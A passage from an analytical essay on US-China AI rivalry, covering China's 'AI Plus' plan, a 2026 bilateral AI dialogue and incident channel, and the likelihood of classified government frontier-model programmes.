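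Sceptics point out that the same Chinese term can mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any modern chatbot. They put more weight on detailed plans and budgets than on slogans. The most detailed plan is "AI Plus", which the Chinese government published in August 2025. Its targets for AI use by people and businesses include over 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. The plan is mainly about factories, hospitals, schools and public services.

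I find the sceptics more convincing about what the Chinese government has done so far. A state that expected AGI to decide its future would probably concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, but China has spread its chips over many companies and local governments. The government's aims could change quickly, however, and the two goals overlap. Data centres that serve hospitals can also train models, and a company can pursue AGI even if the government didn't plan it.

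Whoever is right about China's aims, the rivalry's effect on the United States depends on what Americans believe. If they believe they are in a race, that belief can keep the country from slowing down even if China isn't racing. China's actual aims matter more for whether an agreement is possible, because a government that mainly wants useful applications gives up little by accepting limits on the most powerful models.

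### Talks between the two governments

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but Reuters reported that Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the term "Super Intelligence". The plainer name therefore doesn't prove that China cares less about superintelligence.

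The announcement set no limit on development. Each government would learn about accidents through an incident channel, but restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models depends on each side quickly seeing when the other stops. Talks could later lead to that kind of monitoring. For now, Trump's remark the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" is a better guide to the rate of development than the announcement.

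### Classified programmes

All these estimates of state influence could be too low, because a government might be secretly training its own frontier model or paying a company through a classified contract.

It seems unlikely that the United States has a secret model at the frontier. By the end of 2025 OpenAI's data centres used about as much power as two large nuclear reactors produce, and a project of similar size would be hard to hide from chip suppliers, power companies and satellites. The Pentagon's behaviour also suggests that it has no such model. Ma (2026) reports that Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said it was a shock to discover how much the Department relied on Claude. Losing Claude would have mattered less if the Department had an equally good model of its own. Michael might not know about every classified programme, but a defence official told Axios that removing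 Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass", and the Department turned at once to another commercial laboratory.

Secret use of commercial models is much more likely, and much easier to hide. A military can adapt an existing model with a small fraction of the computing power needed to train one, and anyone can download Chinese open models without telling their developers. Such work could produce dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that never appear on a public index. It would affect the direction of AI development inside the military but would not advance the commercial frontier.
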